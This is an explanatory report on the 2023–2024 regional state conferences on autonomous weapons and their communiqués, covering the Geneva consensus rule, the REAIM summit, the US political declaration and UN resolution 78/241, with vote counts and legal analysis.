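# Regional state conferences on autonomous weapons and their communiqués, 2023–2024

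## Why states began to meet outside the Geneva talks

Between February 2023 and April 2024, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria each hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons systems. They held these conferences outside the UN talks in Geneva, which had covered the same weapons since 2014 without producing a treaty. The conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone ended with communiqués, which are political texts that create no legal duty. In them, the states of each region called for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. Austria, the last host, issued a chair's summary, which is written in the host's own name and does not need other participants' approval.

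### The weapons

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). States have never agreed on a definition. The one used here is close to the broad description in *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), an informal note by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

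The same armed drone and missile can be used as a remote-controlled weapon or an autonomous one. With remote control, an operator watches the video feed, picks out a vehicle and fires. With autonomy, a crew sends the drone to patrol a stretch of road, and its software releases a missile whenever the sensor readings match the profile of a tank. The crew chooses the road and the profile, but nobody chooses which vehicle to hit or when. In *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Orr (2023) warned that a software update or a change of military doctrine could be enough to turn today's remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones.

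### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that had 128 parties in March 2025. Its restrictions on particular weapons are in five attached protocols. One bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and campaigners cite it as proof that states can outlaw a weapon in advance. A further protocol could deal with autonomous weapons in the same way.

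CCW parties held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, every CCW party is a member, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend.

Both the group and the convention's parties decide by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion defined consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". The definition appears in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which it wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to persuade governments to leave Geneva for another forum.

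A treaty negotiation needs a mandate, the decision that authorises a body to draft legal text. Under the CCW, a mandate normally needs approval at two stages, and a single delegation can block it at either one. The GGE first adopts a report, drafted by its chair, that recommends the mandate. The parties then approve the recommendation at their annual meeting or at a review conference, held about every five years. If a delegation objects, the chair must cut the disputed passage or end the session without a report. This favours the state that wants the fewest restrictions, because it remains free to build what it likes whether talks continue or collapse.

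The effect of the consensus rule was clearest in December 2021. The chair, Ambassador Pecsteen of Belgium, had drafted a report that proposed a new group for 2022 with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". On the last day, a small number of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the rule to remove the passage. The final report recommended no mandate, according to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, an account by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The parties met the following week for their Sixth Review Conference. According to Human Rights Watch, most of them wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed. The conference settled on a mandate for the next year to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures",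 which meant that any state could still block agreement.

Before that, the talks had produced one agreed text, a set of ten guiding principles that the parties accepted in 2018 and expanded to eleven in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) applies to these weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. According to Digital Watch's summary in *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, the eleventh principle is that the interaction between people and machines should keep any use within the law. The principles ban nothing, but in March 2023 Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called them the last substantive agreement the forum had reached, in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*.

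In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the group's agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. As a result, the group lost two of its five meeting days and held the other three as informal sessions behind closed doors. In July Germany proposed 20 days of meetings for 2023, but Russia and a few others resisted the proposal.

The opponents also defended the weapons themselves. Russia, India and the United States told the July meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that a machine cannot panic. Cuba's delegate replied that a human tendency to panic might be a good thing. This disagreement would have been hard to settle under any voting rule, but because the talks required consensus, the majority could not go ahead without settling it.

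### What the majority wanted

By 2022 most states that favoured a treaty agreed on its outline, which diplomats call "prohibitions and regulations" or the two-track approach. States would ban some autonomous weapons outright and limit the use of the rest. They disagreed about how much to ban. Seven European states proposed forbidding weapons that lack human control altogether. The ICRC wanted to go further. In *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), it told the GGE that it wanted to ban weapons whose effects people cannot predict and any autonomous weapon designed or used against people. Orr gave examples of limits on the remaining weapons. Forces might use them only against clearly military objects such as tanks or missiles, where no civilians are present, and within a bounded area and time, with a person able to switch them off.

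Many of these proposals rest on "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep enough control over the use of force to judge it and answer for it. This term also has no agreed definition. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Stop Killer Robots explained that it chose "control" because the word is already common in international law and is stronger than "judgment" or "intervention", which a few states preferred. It added "meaningful" to rule out a merely nominal role, such as that of an operator who has one second to approve each strike a computer proposes. Such an operator would hardly meet the standard.

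### States without a vote in Geneva

Under the CCW's consensus rule, only states that have joined the convention can block a text or help to adopt one. Other states may only observe the GGE. In July 2023 Michael Jones, who heads the security agency of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), told a workshop in Port of Spain that only four Caribbean member states were CCW parties, and that just one of them and one Caribbean observer had attended a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons since 2014. "Hence, our voices are not heard", he said (Jamaica Observer, 2023). Since most of the Caribbean parties had also stayed away, membership explains only part of the region's absence. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed five CARICOM states in March 2025, including Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago. Nine others, including the Bahamas, Barbados and Guyana, had not joined.

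States had left consensus forums before, and Human Rights Watch held up three treaties as models. After a CCW review conference in 1995 failed to ban landmines, Canada gathered 75 states in Ottawa in October 1996, and within a year governments had adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. Norway announced its own process on cluster munitions on the last day of the 2006 review conference, and 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted in 2016 to open the negotiations that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In all three cases, sympathetic governments hosted a series of conferences that built support before the final negotiation.

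One drawback of negotiating outside Geneva is that major military powers may not join the resulting treaty. China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch argues that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that stay out, and cites the destruction of more than 55 million mines. It is less certain that stigma would work as well on autonomous weapons, which may look no different from piloted ones. The states that invest most in them are also largely those that resisted a treaty in Geneva.

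### The joint statement of 70 states

On 21 October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt read out a statement on autonomous weapons on behalf of 70 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and in which every UN member has a vote. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* describes it as the first joint statement on the subject at the General Assembly and the largest ever from a cross-regional group. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan signed alongside long-standing supporters of a treaty. Of the six governments that later hosted conferences, all but Trinidad and Tobago signed. Russia, China, India and Israel did not sign.

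In the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), 70 states agreed that autonomy in weapons raises serious humanitarian, legal, security and ethical concerns, and that humans must remain accountable for the use of force. They noted growing agreement on the two-track approach and spoke of "internationally agreed rules and limits", but did not settle whether those rules should be legally binding. Their list of possible measures ran from "principles" and "good practices" to "limitations and constraints", which supporters of a treaty and of a voluntary code could both accept. They used the words "control", "judgement" and "involvement" while acknowledging that states understand them differently. The ban they described covers only weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so this ban would add much less than the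 ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

According to Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by an advocacy group that favours a treaty, the drafters deliberately kept the statement vague to give it broad appeal, and did not address what legal form an outcome should take or whether the CCW was the only way forward. Article 36 valued the statement because of which states had joined it. The 70 states also welcomed two conferences planned for the coming months that turned out to have very different aims, one in the Netherlands on military AI and one in Costa Rica on autonomous weapons.

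### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit instead produced a 25-point call to action (REAIM, 2023), in which no point contains the word "weapon" or "autonomous". Its endorsers agree to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. They stress safeguards, human oversight and training, and invite states to write national strategies.

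The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers, including the United States, China and Palestine, although the Dutch foreign minister said at the closing session that there were more than 60. The organisers had not invited Russia. The list does not include Brazil, India, Israel, South Africa or any Caribbean state. Luxembourg is the only one of the six later conference hosts on it.

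On the second day the U.S. Department of State (2023) proposed a rival text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It listed twelve sets of "best practices", such as rigorous testing and steps to reduce unintended bias, which the United States invited other states to endorse. No endorsements had been announced by October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. On 1 November, the US government announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised text with ten measures.

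Both texts are much broader in scope than a treaty on autonomous weapons would be, but have much less legal force. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. He and Jenks also state that it neither changes nor adds to the endorsing states' legal obligations. The call to action is only an invitation, so a state could endorse both texts without giving up any weapon it had planned.

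### The argument over voluntary norms

The sponsors' reasons for this went beyond a wish to avoid obligations and included speed. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, compared the pace of ChatGPT's development with governments' record in reaching agreements and concluded that there was no time to lose. He also argued that military AI is "much more about risk management" than about traditional arms control. In support of that view, endorsers of the call to action accept that they cannot fully foresee what AI will do across so many military uses, which is a reason for caution about fixing rules in law. Under point 8, they also accept that late adoption may bring "a military disadvantage" and that premature adoption may cause accidental harm.

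The United States also argues that AI may help armed forces obey existing law and protect civilians, so the useful task is to spread good practice. Steene and Jenks present the declaration as a first step towards stronger norms. The argument that the voluntary texts are broader also has some merit. They cover software that recommends targets to a human commander, which a treaty confined to weapons that select and strike targets would not.

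Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had rejected this approach well before the summit in The Hague. In March 2019 the campaign ruled out political declarations, codes of conduct and anything else short of new international law (Human Rights Watch 2019). After the summit, the campaign criticised the Dutch and American texts as "vague and incoherent visions", and one of its officials called the US declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Docherty and Wareham argued in Just Security that both texts accept the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law. They added that voluntary measures suit governments that oppose a treaty but want to be seen doing something, and could encourage more investment in the weapons.

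Docherty and Wareham offer no evidence for their prediction about investment. The suspicion about motives has more support, since the United States had helped to block a negotiating mandate in Geneva fourteen months earlier. But the two sides disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. If humanitarian law already forbids the worst of these weapons, armies need testing, training and supervision, all of which a declaration can promote. Docherty and Wareham hold that the law was written for humans, not machines, in which case even careful compliance would not close the gap. Latin American and Caribbean governments took the second view a week after the Hague summit, when more than 30 states called in the Belén Communiqué for the urgent negotiation of a treaty.

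## Belén, Luxembourg and Port of Spain, February to September 2023

### The conference at Belén

The government of Costa Rica and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation, held the first regional conference on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) places the conference in Belén de Heredia, the town near San José that gave the communiqué its name.

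Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister of multilateral affairs, and Maritza Chan, its ambassador to the UN in New York, presented the finished text. Costa Rica later helped to bring a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the conference, Guillermet-Fernández had told a meeting of Stop Killer Robots that his government wanted a binding instrument and that "we cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*, 2023).

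Nearly every government in the region sent representatives, and Just Security lists 13 observer states: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States had both helped remove the negotiating mandate from the Geneva group's report in 2021. They could not do the same to the Belén communiqué, because it was a text of Latin American and Caribbean states alone, but they could decline to join in what it proposed. Asked about the communiqué a week later, the US State Department told the defence news site Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument (*State Department response to Breaking Defense*, 2023).

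Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference by video that nine years of attempts to produce a regulatory framework had failed, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*. Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, warned of a loss of control over the use of force. Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, focused on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. The delegates had therefore heard a fairly specific account of what a treaty might ban, but they did not include it in the communiqué.

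### The text of the communiqué

Costa Rica later submitted the full communiqué to the UN Secretary-General, whose office printed it in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of governments' views. The communiqué fills little more than a page, with eight lettered paragraphs of reasons followed by four numbered actions. It does not define an autonomous weapon or meaningful human control.

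The first and fourth lettered paragraphs both mention human control. In the fourth, the delegates call it "paramount" for preventing the "further dehumanization of warfare" and for ensuring that individuals are accountable and states responsible for what their weapons do. These two purposes could lead to different rules. If a commander accepted responsibility in advance for every strike by an autonomous weapon, that might satisfy a demand for accountability, but software would still choose whom to kill. Naming a responsible commander would not satisfy someone who objects to this on grounds of human dignity.

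The communiqué's second paragraph refers to an "urgent need for new prohibitions and regulations", grounded in "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The second quotation comes from the Martens Clause, which the communiqué does not name. The clause, named after a Russian delegate, dates from the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Under it, civilians and soldiers still have the protection of customary law, humanity and public conscience where no treaty rule applies.

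Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On a broad reading, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends the public conscience, even if no specific rule forbids it. The delegates at Belén did not need to choose between these readings, because they used the clause's language as a reason to write new rules and did not claim that autonomous weapons were already illegal.

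The states at Belén were clearer about whether existing law is enough. The third paragraph of their communiqué calls for "developing and strengthening the international legal framework" to prevent displacement, civilian deaths and injuries, and the destruction of civilian objects. This put the region at odds with the US declaration of the previous week, which added nothing to states' legal obligations.

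The remaining paragraphs cite the region's part in the Geneva talks, the joint statement of 70 states, the 2014 proclamation in Havana of Latin America and the Caribbean as a "Zone of Peace", and a draft "protocol VI" to the CCW. According to Argentina's submission in the UN collection, 13 countries proposed this protocol in July 2022. They included Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which all hosted conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of the governments calling for a treaty at Belén had therefore already drafted one for the CCW, where talks had stalled.

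### Urgent negotiation, in an unnamed forum

The delegates "acknowledge the need for further actions", chiefly working together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would ban some uses of autonomy in weapons and limit others. The other actions are taking an active part in advancing common positions and working with international organisations, civil society and academics. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) treats the text as a commitment to a clear common goal. Acknowledging the need for action is slightly weaker than committing to it, but the difference matters little because a communiqué creates no legal duty.

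Under the last action, the states would continue their discussions and develop possible recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums". Campaigners attached great importance to those words. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums". The *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI and other technologies, described this as an attempt at "gradually sidelining" the Geneva talks.

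The communiqué records no such decision. It names the CCW first and leaves the other forums open, although Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago told the conference that they would welcome action in various venues, notably the UN General Assembly or Human Rights Council. Some of the region's governments also kept working in Geneva. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined the sponsors of the draft protocol, who presented a revised version there in May. Article 36 gives a more modest and probably more accurate assessment, that the conference set no roadmap but made political work outside the CCW normal and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat in it.

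The word "prohibitions" was just as open. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law*, from a British association that supports the UN, took it to suggest that the states wanted to ban systems that target humans. Nothing in the communiqué specifies this. The submissions that governments sent to the UN in 2024 show how far apart their readings could be:

- Costa Rica wanted to ban every autonomous weapon whose critical functions lack meaningful human control, including weapons whose functions people cannot predict or explain.
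- Cuba wanted to ban the manufacture, possession and use of fully autonomous weapons, and to regulate semi-autonomous ones, among which it counted drones.
- Argentina supported a distinction between prohibition and regulation, but opposed any measure that would limit states' right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies. It also wanted political declarations and codes of conduct alongside binding rules, and called the CCW the appropriate forum.

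A new government had taken office in Argentina in December 2023, so Argentina's submission may not reflect what its delegates thought at Belén. Still, a state could hold any of these positions and support the communiqué.

### How many states endorsed it

The Costa Rica News and The Tico Times reported that representatives of 33 countries had agreed to the text. This is the most common figure, and Article 36 and UNA-UK also used it. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch wrote "more than 30".

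The official text can't be used to check the figure of 33, because it doesn't list endorsers and refers only to "the delegates of the Latin American and Caribbean States". The figure may well be a count of the region's countries rather than of the delegations present. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the bloc to which all the region's independent countries belong, has exactly 33 members, as Peoples Dispatch noted in its report on the bloc's January summit.

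Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) supports this suspicion. It attributes the call to 33 states but names only 29 as participants. Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and St Kitts and Nevis are missing from the list. Some of them may have taken part anyway, or endorsed the text from their capitals. Without a roll of endorsers, "more than 30" reasonably describes what contemporaries reported, while a published list names 29 states as participants in the conference.

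### The Ibero-American endorsement

On 25 March 2023, a month after the Belén conference, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries met in Santo Domingo and issued a special communiqué on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, "echoing" the one from Belén. Twenty-two states jointly submitted it to the UN the following year. Nineteen were Latin American, including Nicaragua, which was not on the list of participants at Belén. The other three were Andorra and two NATO members, Portugal and Spain. They were the first European states to support the call for urgent negotiation.

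Most of the wording is identical, and none of the changes narrowed down what a treaty would ban. The leaders added human rights law to the sources that should guide new rules, and spelled out the principles of humanitarian law that the Belén communiqué had mentioned only in general terms: distinction (attacking only military targets), necessity and proportionality. They extended responsibility to "non-State armed groups" as well as states, and added the human rights of victims. They also dropped the word "urgent" from the paragraph on the need for new rules, but kept it in the call for negotiation.

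### Luxembourg, April 2023

Luxembourg's defence minister, François Bausch, convened the next conference on 25 and 26 April. The Future of Life Institute had announced it as a "multistakeholder" conference, meaning one with participants from outside government as well as officials. It was a public conference for discussion rather than a meeting to set out a regional bloc's position. It fed into a national working group in Luxembourg, and no joint declaration by the participating states is known.

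That format was consistent with Luxembourg's earlier positions. Luxembourg had signed the joint statement of 70 states and endorsed the call to action in The Hague, neither of which required governments to support a treaty. The conference therefore cannot count as European support for the demand made at Belén, but it showed that a government on good terms with the sponsors of voluntary norms thought autonomous weapons deserved their own conference.

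### Port of Spain, September 2023

Regional bodies in the Americas continued to adopt texts in 2023. By the time the Caribbean states met, the General Assembly of the Organization of American States and the Central American Parliament had each adopted a resolution that year, and the Central American Integration System had issued a communiqué. Orr urged the Caribbean governments to add a "strong regional declaration" on negotiating new law.

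They did so at a conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September. CARICOM IMPACS, the Caribbean Community's agency for crime and security, organised it with support from the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* names the campaign itself and one of its members, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, as partners. A workshop in the same city in July had covered joining the CCW, so states in the region were seeking a voice in the Geneva talks while preparing a position that did not depend on taking part in them.

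Like the Belén Communiqué, the CARICOM Declaration calls for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. It goes further by specifying that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable, and those used against persons. These prohibitions closely match the two bans that the ICRC had proposed in Geneva. CARICOM governments adopted them as their position six months after they had been themes of a speech at Belén.

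The ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons probably adds less to existing law. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether an attack would spare civilians, and Austria told the UN in 2024 that such weapons would already violate humanitarian law. A specific rule would still help, because governments could apply it when they design or buy a weapon instead of arguing about each attack afterwards. But the rule would need to define how much uncertainty is too much, since even artillery shells do not land exactly where gunners aim them. The declaration's terms "unpredictable" and "uncontrollable" do not set that limit.

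The ban on use against persons is a larger step. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so a government could argue that a machine that fired only at enemy soldiers would be lawful. The CARICOM formula would still ban it. In 2022 the 70 states had agreed only that weapons nobody could use lawfully should be off limits. A government that accepted no more than that could support the Belén Communiqué but could hardly support the CARICOM Declaration.

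Norwegian People's Aid and Mines Action Canada, two organisations that work on landmines, argue for such a ban in the United Nations collection. Soldiers may not be attacked once they surrender or are badly wounded, which can happen within seconds. The groups argue that a weapon that fires when its sensors match a fixed profile is poorly suited to detecting this change, and say they have seen no good evidence that engineers could build one that would detect it reliably. As a precedent, they cite the many states that have banned anti-personnel mines outright but only regulated anti-vehicle mines.

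The precedent shows that a rule based on the type of target can work, but also where it would be contested. Anti-vehicle mines kill people too, and an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks will kill their crews. A treaty would have to distinguish between aiming at a person and aiming at an object with people inside. China raised a broader objection, telling the UN that blanket bans would undermine states' legitimate defence capabilities, although it was willing to consider a treaty against a class of "unacceptable" weapons. Better software would weaken the argument about surrender, but not the objection that a machine should never select a human to kill.

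The declaration also gives more attention to crime. According to Stop Killer Robots, it stresses the risk that autonomous weapons will reach non-state actors, "including criminals and terrorist groups". The Belén Communiqué does not mention this risk, and the Ibero-American text mentions armed groups only in connection with responsibility. The concern is understandable, since a crime and security agency organised the conference. Costa Rica later warned that gangs could use such weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack the police. A treaty would not bind gangs, but limits on production and transfer might reduce the number of weapons they could obtain.

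Whether the declaration brought in any new states depends on how many endorsed the Belén communiqué. If all 33 countries of the region did, the declaration added none, since the 33 include every independent member of CARICOM. If only the 29 named participants did, it may have added Dominica, Grenada and St Kitts and Nevis. Nicaragua, the fourth state missing from the list, had joined the call through the Ibero-American summit. Either way, the gain was mainly in what the states were asking for. All 14 of CARICOM's independent members had a vote in the UN General Assembly, unlike in the CCW, and the Assembly took up the subject the following month.

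## The first UN resolution, Manila, Freetown and Vienna, October 2023 to April 2024

### Resolution 78/241

Costa Rica described the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons as a result of the Belén conference. In September 2023, its foreign minister, Arnoldo André, told the Assembly that Costa Rica would bring a resolution with Austria and Mexico, in line with the Belén Communiqué (André, *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General*, 2023). The communiqué had not mentioned a resolution, but Costa Rica read its reference to "other multilateral forums" as including the Assembly. Austria submitted the draft on 11 October.

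The sponsors asked for much less than the communiqué had. In the final text, resolution 78/241, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons and on the role of humans in the use of force. He is also to invite views from regional organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. The Assembly asks him to report to its next session, opening in September 2024, with the views attached in full, and puts the subject on that session's agenda. The resolution does not open negotiations or mention a binding instrument. It stresses an "urgent need" to deal with the weapons, but "in particular through" the GGE in Geneva.

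One paragraph of the resolution acknowledges the "important contribution" of the REAIM summit in The Hague and the conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago. It does not mention that two of these four meetings had called for a treaty. The practical gain was that Caribbean states outside the CCW could now put their views on record at the UN, and that no single government could block the report.

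The First Committee voted on 1 November 2023 and the full Assembly on 22 December. The committee's votes below come from the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), and the Assembly's come from the United Nations voting database.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
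| Plenary | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

The total in favour fell mainly because more delegations missed the second vote. Sierra Leone, which had voted for the draft in committee, was one of them. The other five conference hosts voted for it both times.

The majority was so large because opponents of a treaty could vote for the resolution too. The United States voted in favour but repeated that the time was not right for a binding instrument and said it would not support a "parallel process" to the GGE. It preferred draft articles that it had submitted in Geneva with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which would clarify how existing humanitarian law applies. Australia gave much the same explanation. Pakistan also voted in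 favour, but it wanted a treaty in the form of a new CCW protocol. The 152 votes therefore show support for a report and a debate, but not all of them were votes for a treaty.

Not all the states that did not support the resolution opposed a treaty. Russia did, calling the GGE "the only and best forum" and saying humanitarian law needed no updating. China said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons once states had agreed on a definition, but it feared that a new discussion in the Assembly would harm the existing one. China and Israel also objected that the draft often dropped the word "lethal", which they thought made the subject too broad. Austria later replied in its submission to the Secretary-General that lethality is a poor way to define the weapons because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

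The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the draft. It kept the one on the conferences by 147 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Cuba and Nicaragua abstained, although Cuba had taken part at Belén and Nicaragua had joined the Ibero-American call for a treaty. Neither explained its abstention in that day's debate. Iran, which also abstained, objected to praising an event that had deliberately excluded some UN members. Iran probably meant the summit in The Hague, whose organisers had not invited Russia. Cuba and Nicaragua may have had the same objection.

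South Africa supported the resolution but abstained on the request for a report, arguing that CCW parties had already made their views clear in Geneva and that the report would be expensive. This was a reasonable complaint for governments with a seat in the GGE, but it had less force for those without one. The next two conference hosts set out to help their neighbours respond to the request.

### Manila, December 2023

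The Philippines held its meeting in Makati, Metro Manila, on 13 and 14 December, between the committee and plenary votes on the resolution. The foreign ministry organised it with the defence department and an NGO, Nonviolence International Southeast Asia.

In *Welcome Remarks*, Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo told delegates he hoped the meeting would help each of them prepare a submission to the Secretary-General. He argued that the Indo-Pacific, with 60 percent of the world's population, should help write the rules, and that the rules should reflect the region's own values and security concerns. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023) quotes him as saying that the debate was missing the region's "diverse and crucial voices".

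The Philippines, the host, still sought a treaty through the CCW in Geneva. It was a sponsor of the draft CCW protocol, and Manalo called negotiating the protocol a "viable roadmap" to a binding instrument by 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that deadline in a July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*.

He did not ask the meeting to adopt this view. "The goal is not to speak in one voice," he said. A common position would have been hard to reach across the region. India had just voted against the resolution and China had abstained, while Japan, Australia and South Korea had voted for it and defended the CCW as the proper forum. Latin America and the Caribbean had no comparable split over the resolution.

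It is unclear which of these states went to Manila, because the ministry gave only totals, and those differ. The opening press release reported "more than 30 countries", while the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023), issued after the close, reported 24 states from the region and five observers. The later figure is more specific and probably more reliable.

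Palau's vice president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, told the meeting that small island economies depend on marine life and that autonomous weapons were "a clear and present danger to this fragile balance", according to RNZ's *Palau makes stand against autonomous weapons revolution* (2023). She acknowledged that Palau relies on the United States for its defence, and thanked Japan, Australia and Norway for help with maritime security and clearing unexploded ordnance. Palau still lives with the remains of earlier wars between larger powers, which helps explain her concern. Neither RNZ nor the Philippine ministry reports any reason why an autonomous weapon would damage the sea more than a piloted one, so her argument, as reported, is more about war near small islands than about autonomy.

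The Philippines raised these concerns in Geneva on 4 March 2024 at an event alongside the GGE's first session of the year. Speakers from Pakistan, Singapore and Switzerland discussed maritime security and the marine environment, according to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva (2024). Philippine ambassador Carlos Sorreta called the Indo-Pacific a "region of high tension" in which the use of force seemed almost inevitable. Participants wanted to involve more countries that had not joined the CCW.

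No agreed text from Manila is known. The ministry's closing statement mentions only a plan to publish a report of the meeting. Stop Killer Robots had every reason to count another declaration, but its *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) lists declarations only from Latin America and the Caribbean, CARICOM and the West African bloc ECOWAS.

### Freetown, April 2024

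Sierra Leone hosted the first African conference on autonomous weapons on 17 and 18 April 2024. It invited the 15 countries that were then members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Sierra Leone's diplomats in Geneva had led the preparations and briefed other ECOWAS ambassadors there on 4 April, according to AYV News' *Freetown to host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024).

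In his *Keynote Address*, President Julius Maada Bio (2024) borrowed freely from Manalo's speech, including its call for "open, frank, and constructive discussions". Manalo had wanted many voices, but Bio told delegates that they "must agree on a common approach". He praised Costa Rica and the Caribbean states for seeking one, and urged West Africans to help shape global norms, not just receive them. His foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, asked for a "regional policy" that the states could present to the rest of the world (This Day's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons*).

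President Bio, whose country had been through a civil war, worried mainly that autonomous weapons would be easy to copy and pass on. Insurgents, terrorists and criminals could then use them against governments and "already fragile societies". Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for peace and security, added that weapons able to attack from the air without human control were already in use (Conteh, 2024, *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region*).

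Delegates put this concern into the text they adopted, ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024). They blame "inadequate international regulation of arms traffic and weapons systems" for worsening conflict and terrorism in the region, and fear that criminal networks and armed groups will trade in autonomous weapons. They then commit to four things:

- supporting the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with "specific prohibitions and regulations";
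- strengthening regional cooperation and advancing common positions that help to bring a treaty about;
- working with international organisations, civil society and academics;
- endorsing the process of working towards a common regional position, "as articulated in the communiqué", and carrying it out together.

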